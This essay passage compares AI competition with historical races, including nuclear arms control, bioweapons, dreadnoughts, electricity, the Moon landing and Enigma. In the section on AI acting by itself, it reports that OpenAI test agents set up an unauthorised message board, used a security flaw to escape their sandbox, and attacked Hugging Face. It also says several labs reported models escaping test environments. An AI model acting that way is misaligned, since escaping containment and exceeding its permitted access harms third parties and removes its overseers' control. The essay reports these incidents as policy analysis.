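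Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1948, thought American restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that Stalin and Beria would have seen an American halt as a trick or a sign of stupidity or weakness.

York and Sakharov could both be right. York was asking how much the United States would have lost if the Soviet Union did not reciprocate, while Sakharov was describing how likely it was to do so. If falling six months behind meant a loss of 2 units and preventing a thermonuclear race meant a gain of 100, waiting would have made sense at any chance of Soviet restraint above about 2%. If falling behind meant a loss of 30 units, the threshold rises to about 23%, where the expected gain (0.23 × 100) roughly equals the expected loss (0.77 × 30).

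Sakharov's account suggests that agreement or restraint had almost no chance of stopping the race while Stalin was alive, but Stalin died in March 1953, before either side had a two-stage bomb it could drop from an aircraft. His successors might have been more willing to agree, though by then their own programme was close to its first test. York was writing after the Soviet tests and knew their dates. Truman had to decide without knowing them, soon after the Soviet atomic bomb had arrived years earlier than his intelligence agencies expected. But he never tried the pledge that Fermi and Rabi had proposed, and the United States would have lost very little if the Soviet Union had refused it.

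### An agreement that the Soviet Union broke

In 1972, three years after Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, the United States, the Soviet Union and many other countries signed a convention banning such weapons. The convention had no inspectors, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union then greatly expanded its programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When anthrax escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on tainted meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had broken the convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton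 Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, gives the fullest account.

Inspections might have caught Soviet cheating and also reassured Soviet leaders, who assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had no convincing way to prove that it was not. But Nixon had given up American biological weapons before the negotiations ended, so the United States could not offer to dismantle them in exchange for inspections. A country can also hide a biological weapons laboratory inside a vaccine factory, and inspectors thorough enough to find it would have seen a great deal of legitimate research.

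### Agreements that held for decades

The House Foreign Affairs Committee published *The Baruch Plan* in 1972, just after the superpowers had signed their first agreements to limit strategic weapons. The committee hoped that studying the plan's failure in 1946 would help American negotiators in the next round. By then each country could destroy the other, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats this as the reason arms control became possible. The United States tried to preserve its advantage while it was well ahead, but once neither side could win a nuclear war, both had reason to limit weapons that might tempt either to start one.

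The superpowers first agreed to restrict nuclear testing in 1963. Both had stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Within two months the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

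The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a ban on underground tests, which are hard to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. The 1963 test ban treaty therefore covered only tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but both countries carried out more tests after 1963 than before it.

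In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the superpowers went further and gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. One difficulty was that the banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the SS-25, which the Soviet Union could keep. Fujimoto and Benz describe how experts built a detector that let inspectors distinguish the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off, without dismantling the missile.

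Mutual vulnerability also made inspections less dangerous. Suppose a treaty was worth 10 units to the Soviet Union, not counting what inspectors would learn about its weapons. In 1946, when it could not retaliate against an attack, exposing its nuclear plants might have done 20 units of harm, so it would have refused. By 1987 it had thousands of warheads, many on submarines, and the harm might have been only 2 units. But vulnerability alone was not enough, because the Soviet Union had been able to retaliate since the 1960s and still resisted intrusive inspections until Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations and a smaller military budget, accepted them. Meanwhile, the world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads.

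Verification also couldn't preserve treaties once relations broke down. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons, and withdrew its ratification of a ban on all nuclear tests (McNamara, 2024, *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*). New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year if the United States did, but Trump did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). RSIS, a Singapore research school, notes that American and Russian strategic weapons are now free of formal limits for the first time in more than 50 years.

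### Could anyone check an agreement on AI?

Nuclear inspectors can count missiles and measure neutrons, and other experts can check their results. Fujimoto and Benz say that nobody has a similar way to detect a dangerous AI system before it does harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in an arms control "dead zone", where inspectors could verify an agreement only by seeing a country's military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for instance through watermarks or separate hardware. Companies would join to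 keep access to government contracts and other profitable markets. This could help with agreements on weapons, but it would do little to limit a race to superintelligence, since a company could build the most dangerous system as an ordinary commercial product.

Chips may be easier to check. Hatz's review of 43 works on the nuclear analogy includes a 2023 study by Mauricio Baker, who argues that governments could make verification about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if they focused on hardware and prepared the methods early. Other researchers in the review warn that chips, unlike uranium, emit no radiation to help inspectors find them. Counting chips also reveals nothing about a model whose weights someone has already copied.

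Both sides must also want an agreement. Boudreaux and colleagues think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what a stable balance would look like, as the superpowers eventually did with nuclear weapons. The danger of losing control of AI could give them a common interest sooner, because it threatens the side that is ahead as well as the side that is behind. However, a government can refuse to believe in this danger, unlike the danger of nuclear retaliation.

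### Restraint by AI companies in 2026

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, since Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns by itself.

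The exchange between Amodei and Altman resembles graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, a Cold War idea that McNamara recommends for AI. One side makes a small concession, invites its rival to match it, and then offers a larger one. Kennedy's announcement on testing worked roughly this way. But a company gives up little of its lead by admitting evaluators. It would lose much more by agreeing to slow down, and neither company has promised to do that alone. In February Anthropic had weakened an earlier promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

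OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, and restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. These pauses count against the claim that competition makes stopping impossible. But they were easier than the restraint Oppenheimer's committee wanted, because OpenAI was responding to failures that threatened its own business and could restart whenever it chose.

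On 29 September Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on superintelligence. They agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The biological weapons convention had no equivalent to the auditor. But the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and these measures concern how carefully companies develop AI, not how fast. It also gives American companies no assurance about their Chinese competitors.

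### The talks between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" when they met at the White House in September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. China called it an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

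Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the two countries had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but would go on competing and should have no illusions about their differences.

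Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported on 24 November that neither government had put this in a written statement. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published it. At the Shenzhen summit Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

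Some Americans who once urged the country to win the AI race now warn about AI's dangers. Alexandr Wang, who told Trump in 2025 that America must win "the AI War", is now Meta's chief AI officer. On 22 November he published an essay warning that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, VOA reported. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared it and called for a pause in advanced AI development. In 1946, too, some of the most important American supporters of international control were hard-headed officials who had changed their minds. Zaidi and Dafoe found that these officials' support rose and fell with American progress on the bomb and with how flexible the Soviet Union seemed.

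An alert channel between the United States and China is a modest start, but it avoids the problem that defeated the Baruch Plan, because neither country has to open its laboratories. In June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline didn't limit any weapons. They signed the test ban less than two months later, but by then each could detect the other's atmospheric tests without permission. The United States and China have no comparable way to see how far each other's most advanced AI projects have progressed.

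## Where does the comparison with the bomb fail, and do other cases fit better?

Seven differences between AI and atomic bombs each undermine a lesson people draw from the history of the bomb. AI has many uses, private companies own it, it improves gradually, copies cost almost nothing, its capabilities are hard to count, it may act by itself, and no disaster has yet convinced governments of the danger.

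### Many uses

A bomb has one use, while the same AI model can write software, tutor a child and look for flaws in a power company's network. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that governments should not base AI policy on the nuclear comparison because AI, as a general-purpose technology, is fundamentally different.

Unlike the race for the atomic bomb, an AI race may not have a single prize. In 1946 a country either had the bomb or didn't, but one country can lead in AI research while another leads in factory robots, and both can reasonably claim to be winning.

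The main bargain of nuclear control is also hard to apply to AI. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed "Atoms for Peace", under which countries would receive civilian nuclear technology if they agreed not to use it for weapons. Inspectors could then check whether a country was diverting fuel from its power stations. But a country that buys an AI model to find flaws in its own software can use the same model to find flaws in someone else's.

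Some writers still prefer the nuclear comparison to the one with electricity. Chakravorti (2026) argued in Foreign Policy that AI belongs alongside nuclear weapons because both brought systemic risks, early years of brinkmanship and institutions that could not cope. These reasons concern only how dangerous AI is, so it could resemble the bomb in that respect and still spread like electricity.

### Private owners

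The American government paid for the Manhattan Project, directed it and owned every bomb it produced. In a Financial Times column whose Arabic title means "AI is not the new Manhattan Project", the economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) describes the project as a model of state industrial policy. AI instead grew out of the commercial technology behind search engines and online advertising. Technology companies first paid for it with their own cash, then raised money on Wall Street as costs rose.

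Tooze acknowledges that private contractors also profited from the nuclear race. He cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on it between 1940 and 1996, in 1990s dollars, and says the contractors did their best to keep Washington alarmed. But only the government could buy their warheads, so it could end the work by not buying them, whereas AI companies have millions of other customers.

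A country that is ahead in AI therefore can't simply decide how to use its lead. A president who wanted to keep a model from the rest of the world, or stop work on its successor, would have to overrule companies that have promised their investors a return, whereas nobody expected the Manhattan Project to make money. Investors could also slow the race for their own reasons. Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, lists among the constraints on the race whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of spending over five years.

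Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear attack. Company heads also make decisions that could harm millions of people, such as releasing a model that criminals can misuse. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers can refuse an unlawful order, while company heads answer mainly to their investors.

She also points out that American nuclear planners aim for "surety", meaning weapons stay safe, secure and under control, whereas AI companies make money by distributing their models widely. She concludes that the government must regulate all developers. Her point weakens the case for racing, because a state can't exclusively possess something its own companies sell abroad.

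Private ownership may not last. Physicists studied fission in ordinary university laboratories before the Army took charge in 1942, and a frightened government could take over AI laboratories too. For now, private ownership also affects whether people believe warnings about AI. Einstein had no company to protect when he wrote to Roosevelt. But when the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned of existential dangers and called for a slower pace, Tooze writes, others immediately suspected them of wanting rules that would protect their fragile monopoly.

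### No Trinity test

Martin and Halina point out in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* that after the Trinity test everyone on the project knew it had succeeded. Researchers who study animal minds still disagree about what counts as general intelligence and how to test for it, so AGI may have no comparable test.

AGI has no clear equivalent of a nuclear test to mark its arrival, so nobody can date a monopoly on it the way historians date the American nuclear monopoly, from the first American test to the first Soviet one. A state might so declare victory too early, or keep racing after it had already built what it wanted.

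Gradual progress also makes second place more valuable. The Soviet Union spent enormous sums for four years before it tested its first bomb in August 1949, and until then it had no atomic weapon. An AI company six months behind the leader can sell a product about as good as the leader's was six months ago. A lead in AI is therefore less exclusive than a lead in bombs, unless there is an intelligence explosion.

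Some of Martin and Halina's other objections are weaker now than they were in 2019, when the two made them. They said that no AI project came near the cost of the Manhattan Project, about $30 billion in today's money. The spending in Niall Ferguson's list would be up to 60 times that amount every year. They also doubted that money could buy rapid progress while nobody understood the principles of intelligence. AI models have improved enormously since then, though their developers still don't understand those principles well.

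### Cheap copies

Every atomic bomb needs its own plutonium or enriched uranium, so inspectors can limit the number of bombs by tracking the material. The Foreign Affairs article "The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy", which Minval Politika published in Russian translation, contrasts this with AI, whose components are much harder to trace. Digi24's Romanian summary of the article, *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models.

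AI models are easy to copy, which makes it harder for a small group of states to keep them from everyone else. The Foreign Affairs article describes a proposal by Haydn Belfield, now at Google DeepMind, to let only states with good enough AI regulation have powerful chips. This resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. Belfield's proposal could limit who trains large models and how many copies they run, but it could not recall a model people had already downloaded.

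Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, expects many medium-sized powers to acquire AI-guided drones, because the designs, explosives, chips and open-source models are already widespread. He still expects the United States and China to stay well ahead, since controlling huge numbers of drones takes large data centres. If he is right, a leader would lose its monopoly as others copied the technology, but it would keep its advantage.

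### Nothing to count

The superpowers could agree in 1972 to freeze the number of missile launchers each had because satellites could count them. Charles Ferguson thinks reliable checks on AI are nearly impossible, because a state can hide or falsify software and training data. Rivals also spend heavily on breaking into each other's AI systems, and inspections would help them do it.

A stable balance is harder to reach when two governments can't measure each other's AI, because both may fear that they are behind. During the Cold War, each superpower knew roughly how much damage the other could do, and could see that building more missiles would not let it win.

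Charles Ferguson therefore opposes both an AI safety treaty with China and a ban on lethal drones. He has invested in Nvidia and many AI start-ups, so he could lose money if governments slowed the race. But Vaynman and Volpe, who want arms control to work, reached a similar conclusion about inspections.

### A system that may act by itself

A leader can have a monopoly on AI without having control of it. Gibbons illustrates this with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing AI agents in a sandbox, an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and divided the work among teams. They then used a security flaw to get onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face to obtain information for their task. Gibbons concludes that surety is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons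 than for advanced AI.

Agents like these would also complicate deterrence. During the Cold War, each superpower could usually assume that the other would launch a large attack only on its leaders' orders. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese military network, Beijing would have to work out whether Washington had told them to, and Washington might not know what they had done.

### No Hiroshima

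Hiroshima turned fear of a new weapon into political action, and AI has had no comparable event. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that models had escaped their test environments and got onto the internet without permission. The Foreign Affairs article says this alarmed Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage. It says they are unlikely to produce enough lasting pressure for serious oversight.

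Public concern is already widespread, though. Niall Ferguson cites a poll in which two-thirds of Americans were worried about the speed of AI development and 76% wanted regulation. Hiroshima also didn't lead quickly to control of nuclear weapons. Talks on the Baruch Plan failed within a year and a half of the bombing, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came 18 years after it, following the Cuban missile crisis.

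Tooze adds that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisation, and that the danger people now fear from AI is closer to that of hydrogen bombs. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security centre CISAC, warns that comparing AI with the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack may revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race so dangerous. People who wait for a sudden disaster like Hiroshima could overlook harm that builds up slowly.

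### Did nuclear control work as well as people think?

In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries could have nuclear weapons within a decade. Only nine have them today, and many people credit the NPT and its inspectors. The Foreign Affairs article gives much of the credit to other causes:

- South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, which included threats to withdraw military support.
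- Sweden and Switzerland decided that a bomb would cost too much.
- Argentina and Brazil stopped after becoming democracies.
- South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them as apartheid ended.

India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan all built bombs anyway. The article also says that Israeli air strikes destroyed Iraq's programme. That is too simple, because Saddam Hussein began a larger, secret programme after the 1981 raid.

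Luck mattered as well. During the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear-armed missiles.

An AI treaty modeled on the NPT would therefore reproduce only part of what limited the spread of nuclear weapons, because American pressure also played a role. The United States still has some of that influence. Countries that depend on it for chips have a reason to do what it asks, and Malaysia did so over chip exports. But the United States could not pressure China the way it pressured South Korea.

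### What is the comparison still good for?

Hatz defends the comparison in her review of 43 studies. She accepts most of the differences that critics point out, but argues that writers often use nuclear history in ways that don't require AI to resemble the bomb closely. They take concepts from it, such as deterrence, and warnings from failures such as the Baruch Plan. They also take ideas that might otherwise seem too radical to discuss, such as international ownership of a dangerous technology.

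Her method can't show that nuclear history is more useful than other history, because she included only works that used the nuclear case to draw conclusions about AI. Nearly all their authors had already decided it was worth using. She also notes that recent studies tend to draw on later treaties and inspections, while older ones drew on the 1940s. AI may change so fast that the best comparison changes before researchers finish studying it.

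Borrowed concepts can mislead, too. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth suggests that the AI race is less like a prisoner's dilemma than like Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's prisoner's dilemma becomes Chicken if each state gets −10 instead of 1 when both race. A state should still race if its rival holds back (4 instead of 3), but it should hold back if its rival is sure to race (0 instead of −10), so each tries to convince the other that it will never stop.

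The concept helps explain why leaders might talk recklessly. But in Chicken a driver who swerves is safe, while a state that drops out of an AI race can still suffer if the winner loses control of its system. Giving way is therefore less attractive in an AI race, and an agreement that stops both sides is more useful.

Niall Ferguson and Charles Ferguson both use the Cold War to show what AI lacks. Charles Ferguson describes a system of alliances, treaties, export controls, early-warning networks and professional strategists that grew up around nuclear weapons. He calls it imperfect but remarkably successful, and says that nuclear powers never fought each other directly. But the Soviet Union and China fought on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought at Kargil in 1999, though neither conflict became a nuclear war.

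Niall Ferguson finds very few similar institutions in the United States. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined a body that oversees safety. CAISI, by contrast, has a budget of $10 million, which he says is less than one senior AI researcher earns at a top laboratory. He wants a new détente, or relaxation of tension, based on AI arms control. Charles Ferguson agrees with him about what stabilised the Cold War but thinks broad arms control between the two superpowers is very unlikely now.

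### The *Dreadnought* and the naval race

From 1898 Germany built a fleet large enough that Britain would hesitate to fight it. Britain had far more battleships, but in December 1906 it completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which was faster than any of them and had ten heavy guns where older ships usually had four. This made every existing battleship out of date, including Britain's own. Admiral Frederick Richards, a former head of the Royal Navy, complained that Britain had in effect scrapped its fleet at the height of its efficiency.

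The change helped Germany, which could never have matched Britain's older ships but now had to match only the new ones. If a leader has 40 ships and its rival has 20, a breakthrough that makes all 60 nearly worthless shrinks the lead from 20 ships to one.

Britain still had good reasons to go first. The United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar guns, so waiting might have left Britain behind. Germany paused to redesign its ships and completed its first dreadnought in October 1909, almost three years after Britain. By then Britain had four dreadnoughts and three fast battlecruisers. Germany now had the design too, but Britain stayed ahead because it had more shipyards and could raise more money.

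Fear of the rival contributed to this race, as it did to others. In 1909 British ministers warned that Germany might have 17 of the new ships by the spring of 1912, so Britain ordered eight in a single year. Germany had only nine by then. Germany then began to spend more on its army, and Britain entered the First World War in 1914 with 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. Winning the naval race did not prevent the war, and German shipbuilding had also pushed Britain towards France and Russia.

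A leaked American method for training models with far fewer chips could have the same effect on the country's lead in computing power. But if the method also worked better with more chips, the United States could rebuild its lead as Britain did.

### Electricity and machine tools

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology shifts the balance of power toward the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, even if others invented it. This differs from a common view that a country rises by inventing new industries and keeping the profits for a while.

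Ding's best example is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany led in chemicals and had better scientists, who won ten Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry up to 1914, while Americans won two. But American firms made much wider use of machine tools, which cut metal parts precisely enough to be interchangeable, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Ding attributes this to the large number of ordinary mechanical engineers that American colleges trained. He finds a similar pattern in the late twentieth century, when Japan excelled at consumer electronics and memory chips but computers spread more widely in the United States.

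Electricity shows why this takes so long. Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David found that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power in American factories around 1900 and did not supply about half until around 1920. Factory owners had arranged their machines around a single steam engine that turned long shafts. To benefit fully from electricity, they had to give each machine its own motor and rebuild the factory.

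If AI follows this pattern, a seven-month lead in inventing models will matter much less than which country uses them better over the next 20 years. China's "AI Plus" plan, which sets targets for how widely people use AI, would then be a sensible way to compete.

Ding's theory rests on three industrial revolutions, though, and concerns economic power over decades. Training more engineers would not save a state that lost its nuclear deterrent within a year. AI may also spread faster than electricity, because a company can start using a model over the internet in an afternoon. The company still has to reorganise its work around the model, as factory owners did around electricity, but AI might eventually help with that.

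### The race to the Moon

The Soviet Union put the first person into space on 12 April 1961. Eight days later, Kennedy asked his vice president to find a space programme with dramatic results that the United States could win. The rocket engineer Wernher von Braun recommended a Moon landing because it would require a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviet Union had, so the Soviet lead would count for little.

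Kennedy announced the goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, more than three years before the Soviet government secretly decided to attempt one. The Soviets' giant Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972, and until 1989 the Soviet Union denied that it had been racing. This hidden effort differs from the cases of Germany in 1942 and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, which raced less hard than Americans feared.

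The United States landed the first people on the Moon in July 1969, in a programme that cost about $25 billion. No other country has done it since, so the American lead has lasted far longer than the nuclear monopoly did. The landing brought enormous prestige but hardly changed the balance of power. The Soviet Union was catching up in nuclear missiles at the same time, and in space it turned to building stations. The two countries had also made the prize less valuable in 1967, when they agreed by treaty not to claim territory on the Moon or build military bases there.

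A 2022 study by Joslyn Barnhart, included in Hatz's review, uses the space race to suggest that prestige may also drive the AI rivalry. If so, a country might race to AGI without believing that it would be decisive. A government can also choose a goal that favors it, as Kennedy did with the Moon landing, and AGI favors the United States because it has the most chips.

### Codebreaking

Polish mathematicians first broke Enigma, the German military cipher machine, in 1932. They shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939, five weeks before the war. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read a great deal of German traffic until 1945, and the German authorities never understood how much. The public learned the story only in 1974, when a former intelligence officer, F. W. Winterbotham, published *The Ultra Secret*.

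The lead was valuable but easy to lose. In February 1942 the German navy added a fourth rotor to the machines on its Atlantic submarines, and the British could not read their messages for about ten months. To hide their source, British commanders often sent an aircraft to "discover" a convoy before attacking it. If each use of a secret has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that it has been exposed after 14 uses is about 51% (1 − 0.95^14).

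Harry Hinsley, who worked at Bletchley Park and later wrote the official history of British intelligence, thought the codebreakers had shortened the war by at least two years, though nobody can test that estimate. German codebreakers were also reading the cipher that protected British convoys for much of 1942 and early 1943, so each side wrongly trusted its own ciphers. Britain kept its codebreaking secret from Germany but not from its Soviet ally. John Cairncross, who had told Moscow about Britain's bomb study, also worked at Bletchley Park and passed German messages to the Soviets.

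A state could use AI in much the same way, by finding flaws in a rival's networks and reading its messages for years. The rival could take a very long time to react because it would not know about the intrusion. But a government that keeps a capability secret can't use it to make threats, and gives up most of the commercial benefits. Britain broke up most of its Colossus computers after the war and kept the rest secret, so its engineers could not openly build on them. AI companies usually have an incentive to announce a better model, because doing so brings in customers and investors.

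### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who was first, and for how long | How exclusive possession ended | What the rival did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought | Britain, almost 3 years | Germany built its own | Matched the design but not the numbers | Britain stayed ahead at sea, but war came anyway |
| Machine tools and electricity | No country for long | Firms everywhere could buy the machines | Adopted them more slowly | The United States became the leading industrial power over decades |
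| Enigma | The Allies, until the war ended | Britain revealed it in 1974 | Never realised how much the Allies could read | A large military advantage |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 4 years | Soviet industry, helped by spies | Matched it | Few concessions, then a long arms race |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb | United States, 3 years | Soviet physicists worked it out | Matched it | Both sides became more vulnerable |
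| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, about 15 months | The United States was close behind | Built far more | The first country fell behind |
| Moon landing | United States, since 1969 | It has not ended | Tried, failed and built space stations | Prestige |

The cases differ on almost everything that matters to a state deciding whether to race. Britain and the United States kept their lead in some cases, while the Soviet Union quickly lost its lead in missiles. A longer lead was not always more useful. The United States has been the only country to land people on the Moon for more than half a century, but it has gained little military power from this. Rivals usually responded to a lead when they could see it, but Germany was unaware of one and so could not respond.

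Seven cases are also too few to support a general rule, especially as four of them involve the same two countries within the same 25 years. They are not a random sample either, because people remember the Manhattan Project for producing a bomb and tend to forget races that came to nothing. One of these was an earlier AI race. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned Americans about it in *The Fifth Generation* (1983), and the Pentagon started a large AI programme of its own. Japan's project ended without achieving its main goals.

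A list of races may also leave out the most decisive leads, because people rarely call a one-sided contest a race. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 opponents and lost about 50 men. Suppose there have been 100 technological leads, of which 20 were decisive. If historians remember half of the 80 indecisive leads as races but only a quarter of the decisive ones, their list will contain 40 indecisive leads and five decisive ones. Decisive leads will then make up 11% of the list, although they were 20% of all leads.

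Secrecy keeps other cases out of the table. Anyone who drew it up in 1970 would have left out Enigma, because Britain had not yet revealed that it had broken the cipher. Some states may have had similar advantages since then and kept them secret, so the public record could make leads look shorter than they are.
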